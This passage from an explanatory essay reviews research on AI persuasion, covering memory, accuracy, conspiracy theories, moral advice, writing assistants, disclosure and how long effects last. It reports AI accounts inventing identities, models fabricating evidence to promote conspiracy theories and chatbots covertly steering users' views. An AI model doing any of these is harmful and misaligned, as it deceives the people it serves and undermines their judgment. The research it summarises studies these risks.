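A later analysis found that the AI accounts often invented identities and personal experiences. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used an AI model to label the 1,532 comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release. The accounts claimed an identity, such as a profession or background, in 43% of the comments and appealed to personal experience in 65%. About 75% of the comments cited outside sources such as laws or research, and 93% disagreed with or corrected the person they were answering, though most also conceded something. In 44%, the account used a vivid case to suggest that something was common.

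Jaidka and Ahmed argue that concern about personalization should cover who appears to be sending a message as well as who receives it. A persuader that knows the listener is a worried parent could pose as another parent. This would be a powerful use of personal information, and neither the debate study nor the Levers experiments were designed to test it. It would also count as manipulation by the test described earlier.

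The released comments do not show whether this tactic worked. The archive does not label which comments were personalized, so the invented identities may have been just as common in the generic ones. The tactic would also be much less useful to an AI advisor that people know is an AI. It could not claim to have raised children in the city center, though it could tell a resident about other parents who had.

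### Advisors that remember

Chatbots in ordinary use already keep much more personal information than these experiments supplied. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 entries from ChatGPT's memory, the notes it saves about a user for later conversations. The entries came from 80 regular users who donated their chat histories. ChatGPT saved 96% of the entries without being explicitly asked. About 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained psychological information, such as the user's wishes, beliefs or emotions. One entry recorded a user's fear of failure when making major career decisions.

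These percentages are approximate because an AI model classified the entries. In a check, its personal data labels matched those of human annotators about 74% of the time. Even so, someone trying to persuade this user to accept a risky policy would learn much more from that one entry than from the user's age and employment status, the kind of details used in the debate study.

Two longer experiments tested what happens when an advisor remembers its users. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly varied whether the AI could see earlier conversations, how warm it was, and whether the subjects discussed were personal or political.

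Participants easily noticed the AI's memory, but it did not make the AI more engaging, likeable or helpful to them. It made the AI seem slightly more like a friend, by 3 points on a 100-point scale running from tool to friend, while a warm manner did so by more than 14 points. Warmth also increased reliance on the AI, which included acting on its advice, by about 3 points. Discussing personal subjects increased reliance by about 9 points. An advisor may therefore gain more influence from how it talks and what people discuss with it than from remembering what they said.

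The other experiment was closer to ordinary advice. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One group's AI remembered earlier sessions, another's had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third's had no personal information. Over the five days, people in all three groups came to feel closer to the AI and find it more competent at about the same rate, so repeated contact seems to have mattered more than the personal information the AI had.

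Personalization at first made people in both personalized groups less willing to follow the AI's advice. After the first session, their willingness was a little over a third of a standard deviation lower than that of the group without personalization. The researchers suggest that an AI that seems to know too much too soon may put people off. That cannot fully explain the result, because the AI with memory had nothing to remember in the first session, though its instructions to personalize its answers may have changed how it spoke. The gap had narrowed considerably by the end of the week.

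Memory may still make people more open. Participants in every group revealed more personal details as the five days went on, but the increase was faster when the AI remembered earlier sessions. Participants whose AI had this memory did not report more intimate conversations. At the end of the study, they accepted slightly more of the AI's plausible suggestions in a separate task, but not more of its impossible ones. The findings on disclosure and suggestions both come from exploratory comparisons that the researchers did not correct for the number of tests, so they could be due to chance. If the disclosure finding is right, an advisor that remembers its users would learn about them faster and so have more to remember.

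Neither experiment had the AI try to change anyone's mind about a specific question. The experiments lasted days or weeks and provide evidence about trust and reliance, which could later make persuasion easier. Akbulut and colleagues point out that richer information, such as emails, calendars or browsing history, might have different effects.

### What years of conversation could reveal

A few demographic facts are a poor substitute for years of private conversation. Personalization can help only if different people respond to different arguments and the persuader can tell which argument suits whom. Age and party may be too crude to show this, even when people differ greatly in how they respond.

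Suppose an argument about air quality moves half of a city's residents 12 points towards the car ban, while an argument about shops moves them only 8. The effects are reversed for the other half. An advisor that gives everyone the same argument moves people by an average of 10 points. If demographic facts let it choose the better argument 60% of the time, the average is 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 8, or 10.4 points. That gain of 0.4 points is about what the Levers experiments found. If years of conversation let it choose correctly 95% of the time, the average rises to 11.8 points.

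This example shows that demographic facts can help only a little even when knowing people well helps more than four times as much. But even perfect knowledge could add only 2 points here, because both arguments work fairly well on everyone. If people mostly respond to the same evidence, even a long memory of the listener will add little to the effect of a single argument.

A long relationship would also let an advisor learn from its own attempts. *MERIT* (2026) describes an AI agent for selling insurance that keeps a record of each client from year to year. It summarizes past conversations and tracks the client's trust, price sensitivity and readiness to decide. It also records which kinds of persuasion the client responds to and which concessions worked in earlier negotiations. When it replies, it retrieves the eight past lessons most relevant to the conversation. The reward model in the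 Levers experiments learned from conversations with thousands of strangers what tends to persuade people, whereas an agent like this could learn what persuades one client. An advisor could keep the same kind of record about a voter.

People might never choose to say some of the things that would help an AI persuade them. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot argued against opinions held by 24 people wearing virtual reality headsets. In some conversations, the chatbot received measurements of the person's heart rate and pupil size and was told to infer their state of mind and adapt its tone. Participants moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them. The average difference was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, or almost 10 points on a 100-point scale.

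That is far larger than the effect of personal facts in the Levers experiments, but the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 18 points on the longer scale. The chatbot also had different instructions in the two kinds of conversation and asked fewer questions when it had the measurements, so something other than the bodily signals may have made it more persuasive. The result justifies a larger experiment but provides only weak evidence of how much such signals help.

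A long relationship also builds trust. Switching off an advisor's memory would remove its information about a resident but not her trust in it, so a low estimate of personalization's effect does not show that a familiar advisor has little influence.

An experiment could separate the two effects by recruiting people who had used the same advisor for at least a year. With their consent, researchers would randomly assign each person to discuss a policy with either that advisor or an unfamiliar one, and would also randomize whether the advisor had access to the person's history. Comparing advisors with and without the history would measure the effect of knowledge, and comparing familiar advisors with unfamiliar ones would measure the effect of trust. The Levers estimate covers only the part in which an unfamiliar AI has a little information about the person.

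## Whether persuasive AI informs or misleads

Most of AI's claims are accurate, and Stafford is reassured by the finding that it persuades best with facts and evidence. But this protects people from being steered only if they can tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, or if AI argues more effectively for true conclusions than for false ones. In tests, neither condition has held reliably.

### Accuracy under pressure to persuade

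Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of each claim that AI made in the Levers experiments, from 0 to 100. On a sample of claims, the model's ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The average rating was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for an accurate claim. That threshold is generous, since a claim that is almost half wrong can pass.

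AI tended to be less accurate in the settings that made it more persuasive. The table shows the share of claims that passed the accuracy check when the researchers told a model to argue with facts and evidence, and when they gave it other instructions.

| Model | Other instructions | Told to use facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
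| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

Post-training had a similar effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Using a reward model to pick the most persuasive replies lowered the Llama models' accuracy by about 2 points. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by almost 5 points but did not make them more persuasive.

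More capable models were not reliably more accurate either. Among models the researchers trained the same way, larger ones were more accurate. But in one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for a small Llama model. The share for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released more than two years earlier, was about 13 percentage points lower. We could therefore infer little about an advisor's accuracy from knowing that its general ability is below some ceiling.

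In the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues expected to be most persuasive, AI made 22.1 claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0% inaccurate. Multiplying these figures gives about 15.5 accurate and 6.6 inaccurate claims in one of these conversations, compared with 4.7 and 0.9 in an average one. The listener hears about three times as many accurate claims and seven times as many inaccurate ones.

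### Why falsehood looks like a by-product

Despite these results, Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that inaccurate claims make AI more persuasive. When they told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also had no positive link with persuasion after the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims.

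A more likely explanation is that asking an advisor for many claims makes it both more persuasive and less accurate. Suppose an advisor knows eight solid facts in favor of the car ban and is told to fill the conversation with evidence. Once it has used them, it has to stretch weaker material or make something up. The test with fabricated information is fairly weak evidence for this explanation, because the instruction barely changed how often the model was wrong. If the explanation is right, though, a developer could remove many false claims without making an honest advisor much less persuasive.

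The 2026 study of expert persuaders found that listeners do little to penalize false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether the other side had "lied or made things up". The correlation between participants' answers and the share of claims that were inaccurate was 0.05, so actual inaccuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in people's suspicions. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and were as closely linked to the feeling of having learned a lot.

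Stafford expects people to lose trust in AI systems that spread falsehoods, but these participants hardly noticed the falsehoods. They had about 14 minutes and little reason to check anything. Citizens with several months and access to other sources might notice many more, but only among the claims they thought worth checking.

Whether persuasive AI leaves people better informed also depends on what it replaces. Human advocates are often selective or misleading too. In the expert study, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a finding by Luettgau and colleagues (2026) that conversational AI increased political knowledge as effectively as people's own internet searches. A resident who would otherwise have read only campaign leaflets may well be better informed after consulting an imperfect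 AI advisor.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The most direct test of whether truth has an advantage is to have the same AI argue for both true and false conclusions. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and was then randomly assigned to talk with an AI that either promoted or debunked the theory. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false and 2% as true, so the debunking AI was nearly always arguing for the true conclusion.

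The table gives the average change in belief, in points. GPT-5.2, which the fourth experiment also included, behaved very differently from the other models.

| Experiment | Model | Rise after promotion | Fall after debunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
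| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| 4 | Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

In the first two experiments, promotion and debunking were about equally effective. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference, as standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations where researchers asked it to. One participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior, and was 99% confident after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

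In the first experiment, debunking did produce large changes in belief more often than promotion, moving 16% of participants by at least 40 points compared with 7%. But participants in the first two experiments rated the promoting AI higher than the debunking AI for new information and strength of argument, and they did not find it more biased. Across all four experiments, however, overall ratings favored the debunking AI when Costello and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the AI had followed its instructions. The ratings are therefore mixed evidence about which kind of AI people prefer, but they give no sign that people reliably recognize a misleading one.

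Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments weakened its promotion of false theories much more than its debunking of them. If half of all conversations promoted false theories and the other half debunked them, the standard model would lower average belief in those theories by (12.9 − 11.9) ÷ 2, or 0.5 points. With the instruction, the drop would be (11.0 − 4.6) ÷ 2, or 3.2 points. Part of the improvement came from the roughly 15% of cases in which the AI failed to argue for the theory at all, often because it began setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

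GPT-5.2 went further without any such instruction. Costello and colleagues allowed every model in the fourth experiment to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 did so only 21% of the time. It usually argued against the theory instead, so average belief fell by 14 points. Only 3.6% of its claims in these conversations were false, compared with 41% for Claude, 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists instructions to mislead people, though most had not. This choice mattered far more to the listener than modest differences in the models' ability.

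The researchers also tried to correct the false beliefs. In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the AI's false claims lowered belief by 19 points, leaving people less convinced than they had been at the start. The believer in chemical spraying dropped from 99% to 10%. But participants heard the correction immediately, along with an admission that the AI had misled them, and people outside a study would seldom get either.

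Truth had a larger advantage in what people were willing to say publicly. Participants in the fourth experiment wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Debunking cut the share who would publish a post supporting the theory by 24 percentage points, whereas promotion raised it by at most 9. This caution should slow the spread of false beliefs, but in a public deliberation it also prevents other people from correcting beliefs that someone keeps private.

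People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, by about 5 points for each standard deviation of additional trust. This matters for advisors that people have come to rely on. Frequent AI users moved somewhat less.

### What accurate statements can leave out

Even when instructed to be accurate, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points. In the second experiment, among conversations in which the model promoted a conspiracy theory, the quarter with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, using true statements to create a false impression. They find that the accuracy of individual claims may be only weakly related to the accuracy of the conclusion they support.

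An advisor can palter through framing as well as by omitting unfavorable studies. Suppose it tells a resident that after a similar city banned cars, pedestrian injuries halved and shop revenue rose by 5%. Both statements are true, and a fact-checker who checked them separately would approve them. But injuries fell from four to two in a single year, which could easily be chance, and prices rose by 6% over the same period, so the shops sold less.

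In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), the Oxford researcher Felix Simon describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. The resident can inspect both of the advisor's reasons, but to reject them she needs the number of injuries and the inflation rate, and she may not know to ask for them.

A regulator could respond by checking whether an advisor's overall answer matches the balance of evidence. This would be slower and more open to dispute than checking single claims, but it is possible for questions about injuries or shop revenue, where there is evidence to compare the answer with.

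Questions of value have no such standard. The resident and her neighbor could agree on every consequence of the car ban and still disagree about whether quieter streets for thousands of people justify longer journeys for a few hundred who cannot walk far. An advisor can help them think about this, for example by asking what they would accept if they were among the few hundred. It can also steer them by always raising the same consideration first. A rule that advisors must be truthful is clearly worth having, but it would leave much of the deliberation unprotected, because a reflection period would consist largely of questions of value.

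### Advice on moral questions

Experiments suggest that people readily follow moral advice and that the reasons given for it may make little difference. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 Americans whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Participants first read advice for or against pushing him. The advice came with or without an argument and was attributed to either ChatGPT or an unnamed moral advisor.

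When ChatGPT gave an argument, 70% of the people it advised to push thought pushing was right, compared with 27% of those it advised not to. When the researchers removed the argument, the figures were 77% and 23%. The results for the moral advisor were similar. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a painful dilemma welcome any advice that gets them out of it, and make up their reasons afterwards.

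The bridge case is an extreme dilemma that hardly anyone will ever face, and the study had no group that answered without advice. ChatGPT's answers also dated from December 2022, and by the time of the paper its answers to this dilemma no longer favored either side.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used ordinary situations instead. In one, a man has promised to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice in favor of keeping the promise and four in favor of breaking it. Among 189 British participants, the selfish advice produced answers about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale than the generous advice did. Whether participants thought the advice came from ChatGPT or from a philosopher with a doctorate made no significant difference, although they considered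 the philosopher more trustworthy.

A second experiment tested whether 490 people would take an advisor's record into account. Participants first asked an AI about everyday problems. The researchers had instructed the AI to give half of them useless advice. For example, it told one person with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and buy three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated this advisor very poorly, but when it then gave them a sensible-sounding recommendation about a moral dilemma, it influenced them about as much as the good advisor influenced the other half.

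In the third experiment, Landes and colleagues compared recommendations backed by good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, although absurd ones may have made the advice less persuasive. People seem to have checked that the advice was not ridiculous and then accepted it. This makes it less likely that they ignored the advisor's reputation because they were judging its argument, as good deliberators should.

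This limits how far Stafford's reassurance extends. In the policy studies, conversations with more evidence were generally more persuasive. On moral questions, advice without reasons was about as persuasive as advice with reasons, so an advisor might influence people's values without giving them any reasons to evaluate. Format could explain part of the difference, since the moral studies used a few sentences of advice and the policy studies used long conversations.

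Distrust of AI doesn't seem to prevent this influence. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, found that people generally trusted human moral advisors more than AI but still moved their judgments towards the AI's advice. They moved more when the advice appealed to moral rules than when it appealed to the greatest overall benefit.

Conversation may have a larger effect. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to make their judgments stricter or more lenient. Their ratings moved in the intended direction by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations. They did not notice that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they found it no more convincing than a chatbot without those instructions. The shifts were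 even larger two weeks later, a surprising result that should be repeated with many more people. Participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoing did not change.

### Assistants that finish people's sentences

An AI that helps people write can also influence what they think. Suppose the resident is drafting a comment for the city's consultation on the car ban. She types "The ban would", and her writing assistant suggests "make it harder for small shops to get deliveries". She agrees, accepts the suggestion and goes on to write about deliveries.

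In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from an assistant that the researchers had set up to favor one side. Its suggestions affected the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, extended this to more political topics in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' opinions again moved towards the assistant's. Scientific American reports that most participants neither thought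 the suggestions were biased nor noticed that their own views had changed.

Biased AI suggestions shifted people's attitudes more than ready-made arguments for the same position did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The researchers think this is because people who accept a suggestion have in effect written the opinion themselves. Earlier psychological research has found that expressing a view can change what a person believes.

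*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with an opinionated assistant, found that participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they chose from the ideas the assistant had put in front of them. The resident does care about deliveries, but without the suggestion she might have written about her son's asthma, which she cares about more. Her comment contains no false statements and she would defend all of it, yet the assistant has influenced which considerations reach the city council. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, but its account fits the two sets of experiments well.

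### Labels and warnings

The simplest protection is to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. The European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to do this since August 2, 2026. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested the idea in the week before the rule took effect. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the label together with the chatbot's actual instructions. Those instructions were to argue for a named position, persuade with facts and hide that it was trying to persuade.

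People moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position without disclosure, 13.1 points with the label, and only 6.3 points when shown the instructions. The label had no effect mainly because at least 98% of participants in every group already knew they had talked with an AI. Showing the instructions had an estimated benefit on all 60 policies.

Even a vaguer warning can help. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested this in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Before a conversation about politics, some participants read a short paragraph explaining that AI systems can make honest mistakes, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%).

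The reductions were small in absolute terms, at 1.8 points in an experiment on housing policy and a little over 3 points in one on 15 other political questions. The percentage is approximate because the AI almost always argued against people's starting position, so some of the change in opinion may just be extreme answers drifting back towards the middle. In the second experiment, also telling people which side the AI would take did not work detectably better than the general warning alone.

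These two studies are consistent if what protects people is remembering that an advisor may have a motive, since a general warning reminds them of this and an "AI" label doesn't. A general warning is also more practical because it doesn't depend on a campaign revealing its instructions honestly.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants, either before or after they wrote, that their writing assistant was biased, but their opinions shifted anyway. Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped". This may be because people can resist someone else's argument more easily than a thought they have just typed as their own.

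Warnings also reduce persuasion whether it is accurate or misleading. Suppose an advisor moves people 10 points in each conversation, towards the truth in four conversations out of five and away from it in the fifth. On average, people move 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points towards the truth. A warning that halves every shift reduces that gain to 3 points. The instruction to use only accurate arguments worked better in the conspiracy experiments because it weakened promotion much more than debunking. Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust in AI generally, which is encouraging, but they did not test whether warned participants could tell good arguments from bad ones.

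Honest persuaders may also face disapproval for disclosing their methods. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who saw the chatbot's instructions considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it. Those instructions included hiding the goal, so people might react better to an open campaign. A health agency might still hesitate to use a chatbot to correct a dangerous rumor if disclosing this would make people distrust it.

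Disclosure has a more basic limitation for everyday advisors. A campaign's chatbot has written instructions that someone can show to the listener. If an advisor's slant comes from its post-training, there may be no instruction to show, and the developer may not know about the slant. A general warning would still apply, but a person who consults her advisor every day would see it thousands of times. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that even their more informative disclosure might lose its effect as people get used to it.

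### Arguing back

How much people resist also depends on what they think they are talking to. Geoff Tomaino, a marketing researcher at the University of Florida, ran experiments with S. Jung in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants believed they were talking with either an AI or another person, but an AI wrote the replies in both cases and argued against the participant's initial opinion (Tomaino, 2026, *From People to Prompts*).

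People who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They used fewer words such as "but" and "however" and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Many thought an AI's opinions were fixed by its programming, so they saw little point in trying to change them. Arguing makes people think of reasons for what they already believe, so people who don't argue back are easier to persuade.

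Not all experiments have found this difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a study by Boissin and colleagues (2025) in which conversations about conspiracy theories were about equally persuasive whether people thought they were talking with an AI or a human. Landes and colleagues also found no difference, but their participants read advice they could not reply to. This agrees with Tomaino's finding that the AI lost its advantage when participants received a one-way message.

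The effect also shrank when participants heard that the AI could change its mind, and when the researchers asked them to try to persuade it. Arguing may also help explain why disclosure works. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions reported arguing against it more, by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

The organizers of a public deliberation could use this by asking each participant to try to change the advisor's mind before accepting its conclusion. This would take almost no effort, and an advisor that answered objections seriously would also give people more to judge it by. But arguing strengthens whatever opinion a person starts with, including a mistaken one. Tomaino's questions about exercise had no right answer, so researchers would need to repeat the test on questions with known answers to learn whether arguing with the advisor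 improves people's judgment or only makes them more stubborn.

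## How much influence lasts outside experiments

Researchers measured most of the effects described so far within minutes of conversations they had paid people to have. A reflection period could last for years, and people would reach their conclusions long after many of the conversations that shaped them. They would also have to choose to talk with an advisor. An advisor's influence over a society therefore depends on how many people consult it and how long its effects last, as well as on how persuasive it is in a single conversation.

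### Months after a conversation

The 2026 study of expert persuaders has the longest follow-up so far. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants in September 2026, a median of ten months after AI or human experts had tried to persuade them, and 2,782 rated the British policy proposals again. AI had originally moved opinion by 12.9 points, and 1.9 points of that remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

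The AI's remaining effect was small but probably real, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 3.3 points, or about 3% to 26% of the original effect. Its lead over the human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points.

At the follow-up, the share of the original effect that remained was at least as large for AI as for the human persuaders, at about 14% compared with 5%. The researchers had thought AI's influence might fade faster if its speed left listeners little time to think, because hasty opinions tend not to last. The lasting effect also makes it less likely that participants had merely told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since few people would keep that up for months.

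The effect on donations did not last. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, participants had another chance to give to charity. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave this time.

More of the effect remained in studies with shorter follow-ups. In the Levers experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition, and questioned participants again five weeks later. Claude's effect fell from 0.363 points to 0.206 on a five-point scale, so 57% of it remained. The effect on the share of people who supported the policy fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5, so about 38% remained.

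The two figures differ partly because the scale averaged answers to three related questions, and partly because someone who slips back from "agree" to "neither" loses only one step on a five-point scale but no longer counts as a supporter. The effect of a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case faded at almost the same rate as the effect of Claude's conversations, so people seem to forget an AI's arguments about as quickly as a person's.

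Most of the loss probably comes early. If the effect shrank by 60% every month, about 0.01% of it (0.4¹⁰) would remain after ten months, whereas the expert study found about 14%. This comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different models and issues, but it suggests that whatever survives the first month or two fades slowly.

Some changes in belief may last longer than a shift of opinion on policy. Linch cites a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction persisted two months later. This is possibly because a resident hears new arguments about the car ban every week, while someone who has dropped a conspiracy theory may seldom hear new evidence for it. Nobody knows whether false beliefs last as long as corrections do.

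AI may also be better at making people less certain than at making them more certain. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told an AI either to strengthen or to weaken participants' views on housing, immigration and economic policy. The conversations made participants less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that AI could make them more confident. Some loss of confidence could be healthy at the start of a reflection period, when people are supposed to reconsider their views, but it would be less welcome if an advisor caused it on only one side of a dispute.

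### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

An advisor could try to steer people gradually, through remarks in conversations that they had started for other reasons. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this in a field experiment, which follows people in something close to ordinary life. They randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups:

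- The first group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.
- The second used an unmodified chatbot.
- The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much.

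A standard deviation measures how widely opinions vary from person to person. If one standard deviation is 25 points, as in the earlier examples, the covert chatbot moved people by 0.85 points on a 100-point scale and the open conversation moved them by 9 points. The open conversation was therefore about as persuasive as the conversations in the Levers experiments.

Velez and colleagues also express the effects as 1 and 21 percentage points on a question with two possible answers. This measure counts only people who switch from one answer to the other. If opinions followed a bell curve and everyone moved by 0.36 standard deviations, at most about 14% of people would cross the line between the two answers. The 21-point effect suggests that many participants started close to that line, where a modest push was enough to change their answer.

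The covert effect could easily be zero. With three equal-sized groups and no statistical adjustments, the margin of error would be about ±0.09 standard deviations. Even the top of that range, about 0.12, is a third of the open conversation's effect, so the experiment is good evidence that covert persuasion of this kind is much weaker.

The most likely reason is that the chatbot made too few arguments. Most people seldom ask a chatbot about economic policy, so it had to wait for the subject to come up and then fit its case into an answer to another question. Suddenly listing 25 factual claims would have revealed that it was trying to persuade. Some of its effect from the first week may also have faded by the eighth.

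Secrecy itself is a less likely cause. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment on conspiracy beliefs that varied the AI's goal and what participants knew about it. Belief fell by 9.1 points when the researchers told people in advance that the AI would try to persuade them, and by 11.6 points when they gave the AI no persuasive goal and let it offer only relevant facts and counterarguments. Neither effect was detectably weaker than that of the standard conversation. Announcing an intention to persuade therefore doesn't seem to make an AI more persuasive, and in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, showing people the chatbot's instructions halved its effect.

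Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. This argument is convincing for a chatbot that people mostly use for recipes and work emails. It is less reassuring about a reflection period, when people would bring the disputed question to their advisor themselves and ask for its reasons, so openly persuasive conversations are the better model of what would happen.

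The experiment also did not test some kinds of covert influence. Participants used a new chatbot for two months, which is little time to build the trust a longtime advisor might have. The chatbot always argued against a view the person already held, and people with no view might have been easier to influence. The experiment compared this chatbot with an ordinary one, so the result would not show any slant that ordinary chatbots already have.

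### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A person first receives a message, by coming across it and paying attention, and then accepts or rejects it. A message's average effect on a population is the share of people who receive it multiplied by its average effect on those people. Experiments usually measure only the effect on people who receive the message, because researchers pay participants to receive it.

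In their 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues used this account to compare what it costs to change a vote with chatbots and with ordinary campaign advertising. For advertising, they started from the 5-point effect that remained at their five-week follow-up. They then asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a survey effect would survive in real life, where viewers can ignore what is on the screen. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest, which leaves 0.05 percentage points. An advertisement on YouTube costs about $50 per 1,000 views during an election, or 5 cents a view, so the cost per persuaded voter is

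$0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100.

For chatbots, the researchers paid to recruit real people. Ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat cost $3.68 per conversation, including the cost of running the AI. Offering a $1 reward lowered this to $2.64, and recruiting through Prolific cost $2.39. Assuming that each conversation would have the full 5-point effect, they divided these figures by 0.05 to get costs of $74, $53 and $48 per persuaded voter.

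These figures make chatbots look cheaper than advertising only because the researchers cut the effect of advertising by 99% and did not discount the effect of chatbots. If they had kept 14% of the advertising effect, the experts' median estimate, advertising would have cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and chatbots would have been roughly seven to ten times as expensive. The chatbot effect should probably be discounted less than the advertising effect, since someone who types a reply is paying attention. It should still be discounted somewhat, because the researchers found that people recruited through Prolific were more willing to engage with the chatbot than people recruited on Meta.

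The study's findings about scale depend less on such assumptions. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If 130 million American adults saw the advertisement and responded at the same rate, there would be about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 extra votes.

AI has become more persuasive since then. In their 2026 experiment on the same immigration policy, Chen and colleagues found that newer models had about one and a half times the effect of a campaign video. But if a campaign loses 99 of every 100 people before the conversation starts, keeping one more would double its audience, which would help far more than making its arguments 50% more persuasive.

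### What happened when campaigns tried it

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes candidates in the 2026 US midterm elections who used AI to hold text conversations with voters. One of them, Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, had misgivings about AI but wanted voters to feel that someone was listening. Such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what each voter cares about, and some are also used to try to change voters' minds.

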